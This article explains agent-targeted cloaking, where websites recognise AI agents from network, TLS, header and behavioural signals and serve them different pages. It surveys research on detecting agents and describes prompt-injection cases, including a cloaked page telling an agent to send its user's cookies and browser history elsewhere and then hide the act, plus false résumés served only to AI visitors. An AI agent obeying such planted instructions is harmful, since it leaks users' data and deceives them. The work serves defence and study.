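# Dynamic cloaking against AI agents: how websites serve agents a different page, and why scanners and reviewers miss it

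## What is dynamic cloaking, and how does it differ from earlier cloaking?

In dynamic cloaking, a website detects that a visitor is an AI agent and sends it a different page from the one a person would get at the same address. An AI agent here is software driven by a language model that reads web pages for a user and sometimes acts on them, for example by filling in a form or placing an order. The practice is also called AI-targeted, agent-aware or agent-targeted cloaking. It grew out of a technique that website owners were already using to deceive search engines two decades ago, and security researchers began to describe the version aimed at agents in 2025.

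The agent's page may be hostile, with instructions meant to make the agent leak its user's data. It may also be merely flattering, or shorter, or a tidier copy of the same text that the site's owner prepared for machines. People who ask an agent to read a page usually assume that it reads what they would have seen themselves. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, call this a "hidden presumption", and dynamic cloaking deliberately violates it.

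### How a server chooses its reply

When a browser opens a web address, it sends a request to a server, the computer that answers for the site. The request names the page and includes a few descriptive lines called headers. In one header, the User-Agent string, the visiting software identifies itself. Chrome's string contains "Chrome", and the string of the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT contains "ChatGPT-User". The request also comes from a network address, which the server needs to reply and which usually reveals the company or internet provider behind the connection. Before the browser sends the request, the two machines agree on how to encrypt their traffic, and programs differ in the encryption options they offer.

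Chen and colleagues sort all the information a site can use about a visitor into four classes: the declared name and other headers, the network address and its reputation, the technical traits of the connection and the software that displays the page, and the visitor's behaviour over time.

The server then runs its operator's program and sends back the output, so the same web address can return different pages to different visitors. Sites routinely use this for ordinary purposes. A newspaper sends phones a narrower layout, a shop shows prices in the local currency, and a webmail service shows each customer a different inbox. Cloaking needs no additional technology. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), a report from an AI security company, reduces it to a single condition on the server: if the User-Agent string is ChatGPT's, send a different page.

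The User-Agent string is the easiest of these signals to read and to fake. According to documentation from Cloudflare, a company that answers requests on behalf of many websites, any client can send any string. A rule that relies on this string alone therefore detects only the agents that identify themselves.

### Four kinds of AI visitor

AI companies send several sorts of program out to the web, and an altered page has different consequences for each of them.

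A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collects pages in bulk to train a company's models. A page it collects may influence a later model, though the rest of the training data dilutes its effect, and no user is waiting for the page. A search crawler, such as OAI-SearchBot or Claude-SearchBot, collects pages so that a chatbot's search function can find them later.

On-demand fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, retrieve a page when it is needed to answer a user's question. The fetched text goes directly to the model, which uses it to write the answer.

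A browsing agent operates a full browser, clicking, scrolling and typing, on either the user's machine or the vendor's computers. Agents hosted by Google use the name Google-Agent when they browse the web and carry out actions at a user's request. Google added the name to its public list on 20 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*. Anthropic uses a separate name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers it hosts. Other browsing agents are harder to spot because, as *FP-Agent* (2026) stresses, they use real browsers to do things that people typically do.

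Dynamic cloaking matters most for on-demand fetchers and browsing agents because both work for a particular person who will rely on the result. A server rule that matches a list of AI names may well also apply to the crawlers.

The vendors also differ in how far they let a site turn these visitors away. Sites usually use robots.txt, a file that lists which programs should stay away from which pages, but it works only if the visitor complies. Anthropic states that its bots, including Claude-User, honour the file. OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user starts the visit, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them for the same reason. A site owner who wants to treat agents differently therefore has an ordinary motive to do it on the server, which doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

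### Cloaking before agents

The oldest form is search-engine cloaking, which shows one version of a page to users and another to search engines' crawlers in order to manipulate rankings (The Hacker News, 2025). The crawler gets a page written to rank well for a popular query, while the person who clicks on the result gets the page the owner wanted to show them. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers were describing this as a kind of web spam by 2005 and measured it by comparing a crawler's copy of a page with a browser's copy. Later work tracked it over time in the results for lucrative searches.

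*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists three simple methods used in earlier cloaking. A server can look for a known crawler's name in the User-Agent string or check the visitor's network address against a list. Because some crawlers do not run JavaScript, the code that a page executes inside the browser, the server can also send a plain version of the page to any visitor that fails to run it.

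Phishing sites use the same methods to hide from scanners, the automated systems that visit pages to judge whether they are malicious. The server sends a harmless page to addresses that belong to security companies and data centres, and shows the fake login form only to people on home connections. This helps the site stay off blocklists for longer.

Dynamic cloaking reverses the arrangement used in phishing by showing the harmless page to people and the harmful one to machines. In this respect it resembles search-engine cloaking, which also serves the doctored page to a machine. But a search crawler only indexes the page, so the worst result is a misleading search ranking. An agent uses the page to draw conclusions for its user or to choose its next click.

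Scanners also receive the harmless page. In the attack that Zychlinski describes, the server sends that page by default to people, known crawlers and any visitor it cannot identify. It sends the other page only to a visitor that strongly resembles an AI agent.

### Hidden text and indirect prompt injection

Dynamic cloaking is easy to confuse with text hidden by a page's styling. People see the page that a browser draws from its code, while many agents read the code itself. An author can therefore hide words from people but leave them readable to those agents by placing them off-screen, colouring them like the background, or putting them in a comment or in a label meant for screen readers.

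*AI Agent Traps*, a catalogue of such techniques by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports one test of this on 280 static pages. Instructions placed in the pages' HTML changed models' summaries in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model, without the server having to identify visitors.

Text hidden this way is still in the page that everyone receives. A suspicious reader can find it in the page's source, and a scanner that downloads the page has the text even if it fails to detect it. Dynamic cloaking leaves the text out of the page sent to people, so even a careful check of that page's source won't find it. An attacker can also combine the two techniques. Zychlinski's agent-only page may look identical to the public one and differ only in text that isn't visible on the screen.

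Wording aimed at AI systems appears to be far more common without cloaking than with it. Chen and colleagues searched popular websites for such wording in October 2026 and found it on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to ordinary browsers. The search relied on a list of typical phrases, so it undercounted. They also read the remaining agent-only text by hand and found three more sites that addressed AI systems only in the copy served to agents.

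Much of the concern about such text is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert an agent from its user's task by placing instructions in content the agent reads. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the page's content as text through the same channel, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. It is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent in conversation.

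In Zychlinski's example, a user asks an agent to summarize the products on a website. The page instructs the agent to collect the user's browser history and cookies and send them to another server. It may also instruct the agent to finish the summary afterwards, so that the user has no reason to look further.

Zychlinski calls cloaking an "advanced delivery mechanism" for such attacks, which seems right, since the injected text does the damage and cloaking determines who receives it. Cloaking keeps the text away from people who might report it, though it does not by itself make an instruction more persuasive. It also lets an attacker who knows which agent is visiting tailor the text to that agent. Franklin and colleagues warn that a rule requiring agents to disclose their identity would give attackers the same opportunity.

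Cloaking can also do harm without injection. SPLX demonstrated this with a false biography and an inflated résumé, both served only to AI visitors, and summed up the résumé case as "No injection, no exploit". The agent does what its user asked, but relies on false information. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not help, because these pages contain none. A definition of cloaking that required injected commands would exclude some of the simplest abuses.

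### Six forms of different treatment

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming no malice. They compare the page a site sends to a visitor that declares itself an AI agent with the page it sends to an otherwise identical browser, and they count a difference only if it exceeds the page's normal variation between visits. They sort these differences into six forms. The hypothetical examples below show how each might look on a hotel's website.

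| Form | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | No usable page | An error message in place of the list of rooms |
| Reduction | Part of the person's page | The rooms, without the guest reviews |
| Substitution | Different content | A different price for the same room |
| Augmentation | The person's page and something more | An added paragraph about the conference hall |
| Prerendering | Finished text, where a browser first gets a script that builds the page | The full room list, ready to read without running any code |
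| Agent-directed text | Text addressed to the model | A sentence asking assistants to recommend this hotel first |

One page can fit several rows. For example, an added sentence that gives the model an order is both an augmentation and agent-directed text. Chen and colleagues therefore assign each page the most severe form that applies, and they rank agent-directed text as the most severe.

They reserve the word cloaking for the last five rows. Denial also treats agents differently, but the agent can detect the error and report it to its user. With the other forms, the agent gets a normal-looking page and no sign that another version exists.

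Prerendering fits poorly among the five. Many modern pages arrive nearly empty, and the browser fills them in by running scripts. A visitor that cannot run scripts would find nothing to read, so the site sends it the finished text, which is roughly what a person ends up seeing. Chen and colleagues call prerendering the "sanctioned" variant of augmentation, and readers concerned with deception can reasonably set it aside.

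### The missing witness

Search-engine cloaking was easier to catch because sooner or later a user clicked on the result and saw that the page did not match what the search engine had promised. Chen and colleagues call this user a witness. They observe that earlier detection systems all rely on there being one, because they compare the crawler's copy of the page with the copy a person will eventually see.

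An agent's user, by contrast, gets the agent's answer rather than the page, and many users will never open the page themselves. A user who does follow the link sees the harmless version, which is falsely reassuring. To catch the cloaking, this user would have to compare the answer with the page closely enough to spot a discrepancy, and then suspect the website. Because language models make mistakes, the user would more naturally conclude that the agent misread something.

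### Where the names come from

In August 2025, Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, published the first of the three accounts that gave the practice its current vocabulary. The paper's subtitle describes a "parallel-poisoned web" that only AI agents can see. Zychlinski also uses the phrase "agent-targeted cloaking" in a closing list of future work, and calls for crawlers that could measure how much of it already exists. Chen and colleagues attempted roughly that measurement in their November 2026 survey, which has the same phrase in its title.

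SPLX introduced the term "AI-targeted cloaking" in October 2025 and also used "agent-aware cloaking". The Hacker News, reporting on SPLX's work, called the technique a variation on search-engine cloaking that needs only a "trivial user agent check".

*AI Agent Traps*, which Franklin and colleagues posted on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026, defines dynamic cloaking as detecting agent visitors and conditionally injecting "payloads absent for human users". This definition is narrower than Chen and colleagues' usage because it covers only hostile additions, not pages that a site has merely shortened or prerendered. The paper sorts traps into six classes by what they attack. It places dynamic cloaking among attacks on an agent's perception, along with text hidden by styling, instructions encoded in images and other media, and instructions buried in formatting languages such as Markdown.

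The paper uses "dynamic" to distinguish this cloaking from static hidden text, but it applies the word to two mechanisms without separating them. In one, the trap is missing from the document that first arrives, and JavaScript or a database call inserts it while the page loads. In the other, which Zychlinski describes, the server recognises the agent and sends it a different page from the start. The agent may read the same words either way, but the evidence available to an investigator differs. A script that identifies agents in the browser leaves some of its code in the visitor's copy of the page, whereas a decision made on the server leaves no trace there.

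Franklin and colleagues write that there is evidence that malicious websites can use dynamic cloaking. The evidence they cite is a test Zychlinski ran on an internal website built for the purpose. The test shows that the attack is feasible, but not whether criminals use it.

Press coverage of *AI Agent Traps* has also quoted a success rate of 86%, which comes from WASP, a 2025 benchmark that tests web agents against prompt injection. The paper cites this rate when discussing ordinary hidden text. It is the highest rate at which any tested agent began to stray from its user's task. Agents completed the attacker's goal far less often. WASP did not test cloaking, because its attackers could only write posts, issues and comments on copies of Reddit and GitLab, where any visitor would have received the same text.

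The figure is also out of date. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original WASP attacks no longer succeed against recent models. The attacks had to be strengthened before defences could be compared, and the stronger versions succeeded about 17% of the time against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 with no added protection.

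## How can a server recognise an agent before it sends the first page?

A server receives information about a visitor in a fixed order. It gets the visitor's network address when the connection opens. The two machines then set up encryption and, on most modern sites, exchange settings for sharing the connection. The headers arrive last, along with the name of the requested page. The server has all this before it sends any of the page, so a site can choose a version without running a script in the visitor's browser.

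### The network address

Public registries list the organisation that operates each block of IP addresses. Each large network also has an autonomous system number (ASN) that identifies it. A server can look up an address in a copy of these records and learn whether a request came from a home internet provider, a university or a cloud company. On-demand fetchers run in data centres, and few people browse from there, although anyone using a commercial VPN may appear to.

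A visitor can easily change its address by sending its traffic through a proxy, sometimes one on a home connection. Using a specific address that belongs to someone else is much harder, because the server's replies go to the real owner instead of the visitor. In their survey, Chen and colleagues could copy a fetcher's name and a browser's handshake but could not send requests from a vendor's address range.

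Anyone who runs a server can check a visitor's address, and Google describes two ways to use it to confirm that the visitor is one of Google's programs. The site can compare the address with Google's published lists, or it can use DNS, the system that links names to addresses. For the DNS check, the site looks up the name attached to the address and checks that it ends in a Google domain such as googlebot.com. The site then looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, but only Google can decide which addresses a googlebot.com name leads to.

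### The TLS handshake

Encrypted web traffic uses a protocol called TLS. The visitor's software opens the connection with a message called the ClientHello, which lists the protocol versions, encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports, and the elliptic curves it accepts for agreeing on a key. Each TLS library has its own defaults, so Chrome, Firefox and a Python script usually send different lists.

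JA3, a widely used fingerprint, condenses these lists into a hash, a short code that changes completely if any item or its position changes. A site can look up this hash in a table of known software. Chrome undermined this method by shuffling its extensions on every connection. Ten extensions can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, each with its own JA3 hash. A newer fingerprint, JA4, sorts the extensions before hashing them, so the same browser keeps the same hash.

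The hash identifies software, and often only the library it uses. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that many applications can share one TLS fingerprint. It also describes utls, a public library that can imitate any ClientHello. Chen and colleagues' test client replayed Chrome's ClientHello. Copying a handshake therefore takes only a little more effort than typing a false name. A browsing agent that operates a real copy of Chrome already sends a genuine Chrome handshake.

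Only the machine at the site's end of the encrypted connection can use this signal directly. On many sites that machine belongs to a content delivery network (CDN) such as Cloudflare, and the site's own server gets the visitor's fingerprint only if the CDN passes it on. Kang and colleagues ran their own server program to handle the encryption and record each ClientHello.

### The HTTP/2 settings

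Once the connection is encrypted, a visitor using HTTP/2, a version of the web's request protocol, sends technical preferences. These include limits on how much data the server may send before it must wait, and sometimes priorities among requests. The request starts with four fields for the method, site, scheme and path, and their order varies between programs. Researchers at the content delivery network Akamai showed that the preferences and field order together identify the client software.

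People using a browser never see these HTTP/2 settings and have no ordinary way to change them, but a programmer can set them to match Chrome's, as Chen and colleagues did. As with TLS, the CDN is often the only party that can read them. They are most useful as a second check, because someone who copies Chrome's ClientHello may forget to copy its HTTP/2 settings.

### The headers and the User-Agent string

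The visiting software writes its own headers, including the user-agent string, and even the cheapest web hosting lets a site read them. OpenAI's sample string for OAI-SearchBot includes a full description of Chrome on a Mac before the bot's name. Google gives Google-Agent two strings, one describing Chrome on an Android phone and the other Chrome on a Linux desktop. A cloaking rule has to search for the agent's name, because a rule that treated every string containing "Chrome" as a person would miss both agents.

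Agents that use hosted browsers have named themselves less consistently. *Duet is a polite agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's personal agent, Duet, added "claude-agent" to its User-Agent string. ChatGPT's agent used an ordinary Chrome string when the software developer Simon Willison inspected its headers in August 2025. A server could still recognise it from another header, Signature-Agent, which contained ChatGPT's web address as part of a scheme for signing requests. Customers of Cloudflare's hosted browser can usually change its User-Agent string, but they cannot change several other identifying headers listed in Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers*.

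A server can also detect automation when headers contradict each other. Browsers attach a group of headers, whose names start with Sec-Fetch, that describe how a request arose, for instance from a user following a link or a page loading an image. Some combinations make no sense in a real browser. Kang and colleagues found such combinations in Browser Use, an open-source agent, and inconsistent User-Agent information in another, AutoGen.

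### A request that claims to be Chrome

Suppose a programmer writes a simple fetcher for an AI agent using a plain HTTP library, a package that requests pages without operating a browser. To avoid being blocked, the programmer copies Chrome's User-Agent string. The server might then see something like this:

| Signal | Chrome on a home computer | The disguised fetcher |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A home internet provider | A cloud data centre |
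| ClientHello | Chrome's cipher suites, with extensions in a new order each time | The library's cipher suites, with extensions in a fixed order |
| Web protocol | HTTP/2 or newer, if the site offers it | HTTP/1.1 |
| Other headers | A full set, including Sec-Fetch | A few, without Sec-Fetch |
| User-Agent string | Chrome on Windows | Chrome on Windows |

The address is only mildly suspicious, since the visitor could be a person using a VPN. The server then computes the JA4 hash of the ClientHello and finds it in its table under the HTTP library. Chrome does not use that library to open connections, so the handshake and the name cannot both be genuine. The name is almost certainly the false one, because the programmer typed it, while the library produced the handshake automatically. The older protocol and the missing headers support the same conclusion.

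Kang and colleagues cite a study that used this mismatch to detect bots on a large scale. But the mismatch shows only that the visitor is not connecting directly from Chrome. A price-comparison scraper would look the same as the agent's fetcher. Some office security systems decrypt employees' traffic and re-encrypt it before passing it on, so a person using Chrome can arrive with another program's handshake. An attacker who showed a hostile page to every mismatched visitor would sometimes show it to people.

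Kang and colleagues' results suggest that identifying the particular agent is much harder. They recorded six agents, three traditional crawlers and human visitors on a website they controlled. Their classifier identified every type correctly, but it used request timing and behaviour on the page as well as network signals. After three requests, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, was only a little above 60%. The Claude and Gemini agents configured their connections almost identically, and the researchers needed mouse and keyboard behaviour to separate them, which a server can't observe before it sends the first page.

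### Attackers posing as AI crawlers

Ordinary attack software also often uses an AI crawler's name. *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026), a report by GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, describes automated scanners using the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners were looking for passwords, private keys and cloud credentials that administrators had carelessly left on web servers. Their ClaudeBot user-agent string matched Anthropic's exactly.

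Six of the names belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, traffic using each name arrived in nearly equal volume. It all came from the same 824 addresses and had the same fingerprint, a record of how the software composes its requests. Over 90 days, that fingerprint had appeared with more than 1,500 different User-Agent strings, most of them belonging to ordinary browsers. Site owners write one of the six names, Google-Extended, in robots.txt to opt out of AI training, but no Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions using it were forged.

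GreyNoise checked the 824 addresses against the vendors' published lists and found no match. In the same period, thousands of sessions from the real ClaudeBot did come from Anthropic's range. The fingerprints GreyNoise published also differ. Their opening characters show that the impostor sent five headers and asked for American English, while the real crawler sent eight and stated no language. GreyNoise still advises sites to trust a visitor only when both the fingerprint and the address match, since other software could reproduce the fingerprint.

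Visitors can fake an agent's user-agent name, which is a problem for cloaking sites as well as for defenders. A cloaking site that checks only the name will also send its agent-only page to credential hunters and scrapers using that name, and to any researcher who types "ChatGPT-User" into a testing tool. Checking the visitor's IP address as well excludes nearly all of them.

### Why vendors publish names and addresses

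AI companies publish these details so that websites can decide which bots to admit. OpenAI recommends that sites allow requests from its published ranges if they want to appear in ChatGPT's search results. It also tells advertisers that they must admit OAI-AdsBot, which checks the pages behind ads on ChatGPT. Anthropic says its separate names let site owners control access for training, search and user requests. It advises against blocking by IP address, because a blocked crawler cannot read the owner's instructions in robots.txt.

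OpenAI publishes a separate address file for each of its four bots, and Google has one just for the agents it hosts. A site can therefore use the address to tell whether a program is fetching a page for a waiting user or collecting training data. Anthropic publishes a single list for its bots, so an address on it confirms only the company, and the bot's name indicates which one is visiting. The list gives site owners a reliable way to verify ClaudeBot, which PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* reported they lacked.

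Site owners can get the bots' names from Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, which sorts the main ones into AI crawlers, AI search and AI assistants. The last group includes the on-demand fetchers ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User.

This openness makes on-demand fetchers the easiest agents to cloak against. An attacker who misidentifies a visitor may show the hostile page to a person or an investigator, but a request with the name Claude-User from an address on Anthropic's list almost certainly comes from the real fetcher. A server that requires both the name and the address will send the harmless page to a researcher who copies the name but connects from a university. To see the hostile page, the researcher has to get the vendor's own fetcher to request it, as Chen and colleagues did with a Claude fetcher for part of their survey.

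### Which fetchers supply which chatbots

A site that recognises a chatbot's named fetcher may still not control what the chatbot reads, because many chatbots get pages by other routes. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced these routes with a harmless form of dynamic cloaking. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food. The server filled the blanks differently for each visitor. If a chatbot later named a particular home town for an invented person, the researchers could look up which visitor had received that town.

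The researchers treated each combination of User-Agent string and ASN as a separate visitor and gave it the same details whenever it returned. Each site attracted an average of 592 such visitors. After two months, in March and April 2026, they began asking 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. They told each chatbot to search the internet, then asked a follow-up question about other versions of the site to draw out text from additional sources.

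A chatbot might invent a detail that happened to match one on the site, so the researchers required at least two matching details from the same visitor. A single match would be weak evidence. The smallest pool of possible details had 4,761 entries, so with 592 visitors, a random entry from that pool would have about a one-in-eight chance of matching somebody's copy. Two random entries would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance (592/4,761²) of both matching the same visitor's copy. The researchers also discarded numerical matches and any detail that was part of a longer one.

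The researchers obtained matches for 18 of the 22 chatbots. The other four, including DeepSeek, returned nothing about the sites. By the researchers' count, ten of the 18 repeated text that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Claude repeated details served to Brave's crawler, and its use of Brave was already public. Perplexity and Qwen repeated details served to Googlebot, but their makers had not disclosed any use of Google. The Googlebot visits came from Google's own network, so these companies were apparently using Google's search results rather than running their own crawlers under Googlebot's name.

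ChatGPT repeated the text given to OAI-SearchBot, not ChatGPT-User. To reach ChatGPT and Claude in this experiment, an attacker would have had to alter the pages served to search crawlers, not just those served to on-demand fetchers. This may be partly because the prompts gave a name and a description and asked for a search. A user who pastes in a web address is more likely to trigger a direct visit. All the questions came from one American university's network, and the chatbots may fetch pages differently elsewhere.

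Chatbots can keep repeating text taken from an index after the original page is gone. The researchers took half the sites offline and used robots.txt to bar all bots from the rest. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating details from both groups. A site could therefore serve an altered page briefly, remove it, and still influence answers for at least two weeks, which is how long each restriction lasted.

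Six of the chatbots returned text that the sites had served to visitors with ordinary browser names. Solar, from the Korean company Upstage, used only such names, and Moonshot AI's Kimi appeared to rotate through a long list of them. The researchers did not use TLS fingerprints to tell visitors apart, so their results do not show whether the requests came from real browsers or from simpler programs using a browser's name.

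## Can a site recognise an agent that uses an ordinary browser?

A site can expose a disguised fetcher by finding a mismatch between the software the visitor claims to use and the software it actually runs. A browsing agent in its user's own copy of Chrome produces no mismatch, because it claims to use Chrome and does. To recognise this agent, a site has to examine the browser from inside the page and record how the visitor uses it. Several research groups tested this in 2026 and separated agents from people almost perfectly, but most of the agents were not trying to hide.

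### The user's own browser and address

ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus run in the cloud, but many browsing agents are local. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, while OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with an agent built in. A local agent connects from its user's home or office, and the browser usually sends the same generic User-Agent string as when the user is clicking. When it does, the server can't use the string or the IP address to determine whether the user or the agent is in control.

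*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar agents and people look to a website when they use a browser. The researchers sent six agents to a set of trap websites and also visited the sites by hand. The local agents connected from the same network as the researchers, and Claude for Chrome produced the same three TLS fingerprints as Chrome did when a person used it. Cloud agents can look almost as ordinary by using proxies on home connections. Browser Use and Skyvern reached the sites from 35 and 34 different networks, and a reputation service linked only 1 or 2% of their addresses to hosting companies.

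Two local agents, Claude for Chrome and the open-source OpenClaw, got past every defence on the sites when they ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. The defences included CAPTCHAs, a computational puzzle and Cloudflare's free tools. But these defences only decide whether to let a visitor in, while a cloaking site lets the agent in and only has to recognise it. Fayolle and colleagues could tell all six agents from people and from one another by combining network, header and browser traits, without recording any behaviour. Their human visits came from only two laptops, however, so it is unclear how well the method would work across the variety of computers people own.

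Cloudflare's free controls did little better in a test reported in *FP-Agent*. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, switched on both of Cloudflare's free settings against AI bots and sent seven agents to their site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself and is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Cloudflare also blocked some requests labelled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User while Claude for Chrome and Comet were working, but those requests came from the vendors' servers, and the agents on the researchers' machines finished their tasks. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

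### What a script on the page can record

Once a page has loaded, its JavaScript can use the browser to read details of the computer, including the screen size, time zone, fonts, plug-ins, memory and number of processor cores. Together these details form a browser fingerprint, which often stays the same from one visit to the next.

The browser also notifies the script each time the visitor moves the pointer, presses or releases a key or mouse button, scrolls, or changes a form field. From these events and their times, the script can work out how long the visitor held a key, how soon the next key followed, what path the pointer took to a button and how long the visitor paused before acting. These measurements make up a behavioural fingerprint.

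None of this requires the visitor's permission or shows on the screen. Shops and banks use similar scripts to detect fraud, so finding one on a page is not evidence of cloaking. The UC Davis researchers collected browser traits with FingerprintJS, a widely used open-source library, and wrote their own code to record behaviour.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Most of the studies report their results as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of visits given a label that deserve it, such as the share of visits labelled "Manus" that really came from Manus. Recall is the share of Manus's visits that receive the label. The formula is

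F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both measures are high. When there are several kinds of visitor, researchers often calculate a score for each kind and take the average, called macro F1.

For *FP-Agent*, researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying to a forum discussion. Seven agents made 1,000 runs each, and 56 undergraduates contributed 546 runs on their own computers. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the runs and tested whether it could identify each remaining run as human or as one of the seven agents.

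With browser traits alone, the classifier scored 0.82. With behaviour alone it scored 0.999, and with both it made no mistakes.

Browser traits did worse because they mostly describe the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier could only guess between them. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students and agents used different machines, so this is weak evidence that fingerprints can tell them apart. An agent installed on a student's laptop would probably have had the same fingerprint as the student.

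Agents in the cloud were easier to spot. ChatGPT Agent's browser always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, whether it identified its system as Linux or Mac. Skyvern ran locally but changed some of its browser's traits, so a Mac set to Los Angeles time reported New York's time zone.

For comparison, a person typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds.

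| Visitor | Entering text | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes it with Ctrl+V | In bursts, longer on average than people's |
| Atlas and Comet | Paste it by program | In short, abrupt bursts |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field in one step, or types with gaps under 1 ms if told to type | In short, abrupt bursts |
| Browser Use | Types with gaps of about 5 ms | Mixes short bursts with direct jumps |
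| Skyvern | Inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types with gaps of about 10 ms | Jumps straight to the item it needs |
| Manus | Types with gaps of about 1 ms, holding each key for 53 ms | Jumps straight to the item it needs |
| Students | Type far more slowly and unevenly, often pressing one key before releasing the last | For longer than most agents, and less regularly |

Pointer movement revealed all seven agents. The pointer jumped straight to the target at the moment of the click, whereas a person's hand produces a continuous trail of positions. Some habits also contradicted other evidence. For example, ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Command+V.

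The behaviour a page's script measures can differ from what the agent's code specifies. Browser Use is coded to wait 18 milliseconds between keys and hold each one for 1 millisecond. The page recorded waits of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10, probably because the browser queued key presses and processed them in bursts. A site therefore needs recordings of the agent at work and cannot rely on its source code.

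### Where the traces come from

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that their classifier could catch every agent using two simple measures: how often pointer-movement events occurred and how much the length of a click varied. Both depend more on Playwright, the software library that carried out the agent's clicks, than on the model's reasoning. The team had also designed several measures to capture the rhythm of a model that pauses, plans and then acts in a burst, which they expected to give agents away, but the classifier did not need them.

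The same researchers trained four detectors to separate people from bots, using recordings of people and simulated data for conventional bots. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three of the four labelled between 30 and 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers retrained their models with agents as a third category, the models identified every agent session. A cloaking site that relied on an ordinary bot detector might therefore send many agents the harmless page.

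The human recordings in this study came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who had no reason to type or scroll. Choudhary and colleagues could still detect the agents after removing the measures most affected by this. But all the agent sessions came from Claude and a single automation library, so another way of operating the browser could leave different traces.

### Adding network signals

Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes when it used network signals and behaviour together. They also tested each kind of evidence separately. Their system, MARK, recorded 30 people and 30 runs by each of the six agents and three crawlers. The visitors worked through seven pages, some of which contained small tests. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both read a page's underlying structure, which may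 have let them find the button without seeing it.

Using behaviour alone, MARK was still right every time, excluding the crawlers, which ran no scripts and so produced no behaviour to record. Accuracy fell to 86% with request timing alone, 82% with headers alone and 77% with TLS and HTTP/2 settings alone. The perfect combined score therefore doesn't prove that network signals add anything once a visitor has spent some time on the site.

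Network signals were more useful at the start of a visit, before the visitor had done much. They account for most of MARK's F1 score of just over 60% after three requests. All three requests may come from loading a single page, since a browser also requests the images and scripts that a page uses.

MARK is weaker evidence about local agents than its score suggests. Four of its six agents used a version of Chrome without a visible window, and their headers identified it in at least 93% of cases. All the human participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the classifier could recognise people partly by that laptop. Neither shortcut would work against an agent that runs as an extension in somebody's everyday browser.

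The two studies also recorded different behaviour from some agents. In *FP-Agent*, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, but Kang and colleagues' ChatGPT agent typed each character, with 40 to 70 key presses in a typical session. Skyvern pressed keys in the first study but not in the second. Different versions or settings may explain these differences. A site that learned to identify an agent by its behaviour under one setup could miss it under another.

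### How far the near-perfect scores extend

All these classifiers could assign only the labels they were trained on, and every visitor in the test belonged to one of those categories. They would have given an unfamiliar agent the label of whichever known visitor it most resembled. A cloaking site that treats all agents alike can still work if it confuses Comet with Atlas, as long as it doesn't mistake either for a person.

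Changing the task hurt detection more. The UC Davis researchers trained their classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task they left out. Adding browser traits raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of that gain may be an artefact of the experiment, because the agents used the same computers for every task and their browser traits reveal the computer. Local agents visiting a real website would run on thousands of different computers.

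The human samples are also too small to show that false alarms are very rare. A fifth of the students' 546 runs is about 109. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 109 independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The runs were not fully independent, because each student contributed several. Undergraduates also do not represent everyone who uses the web. For example, some people use password managers, which fill in fields without pressing keys, and people on touchscreens have no pointer to move.

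An agent can also be built to imitate human behaviour. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found that the published *FP-Agent* classifier labelled all 30 sessions from one such agent as human. The classifier's near-perfect scores therefore hold only for agents that do not disguise themselves.

### Recognising the model behind the agent

The operator of a site that has recognised an agent may want to know which language model controls the agent, because an instruction that works on one model may fail on another. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the model from its actions alone, assuming that the site had already recognised the visitor as an agent.

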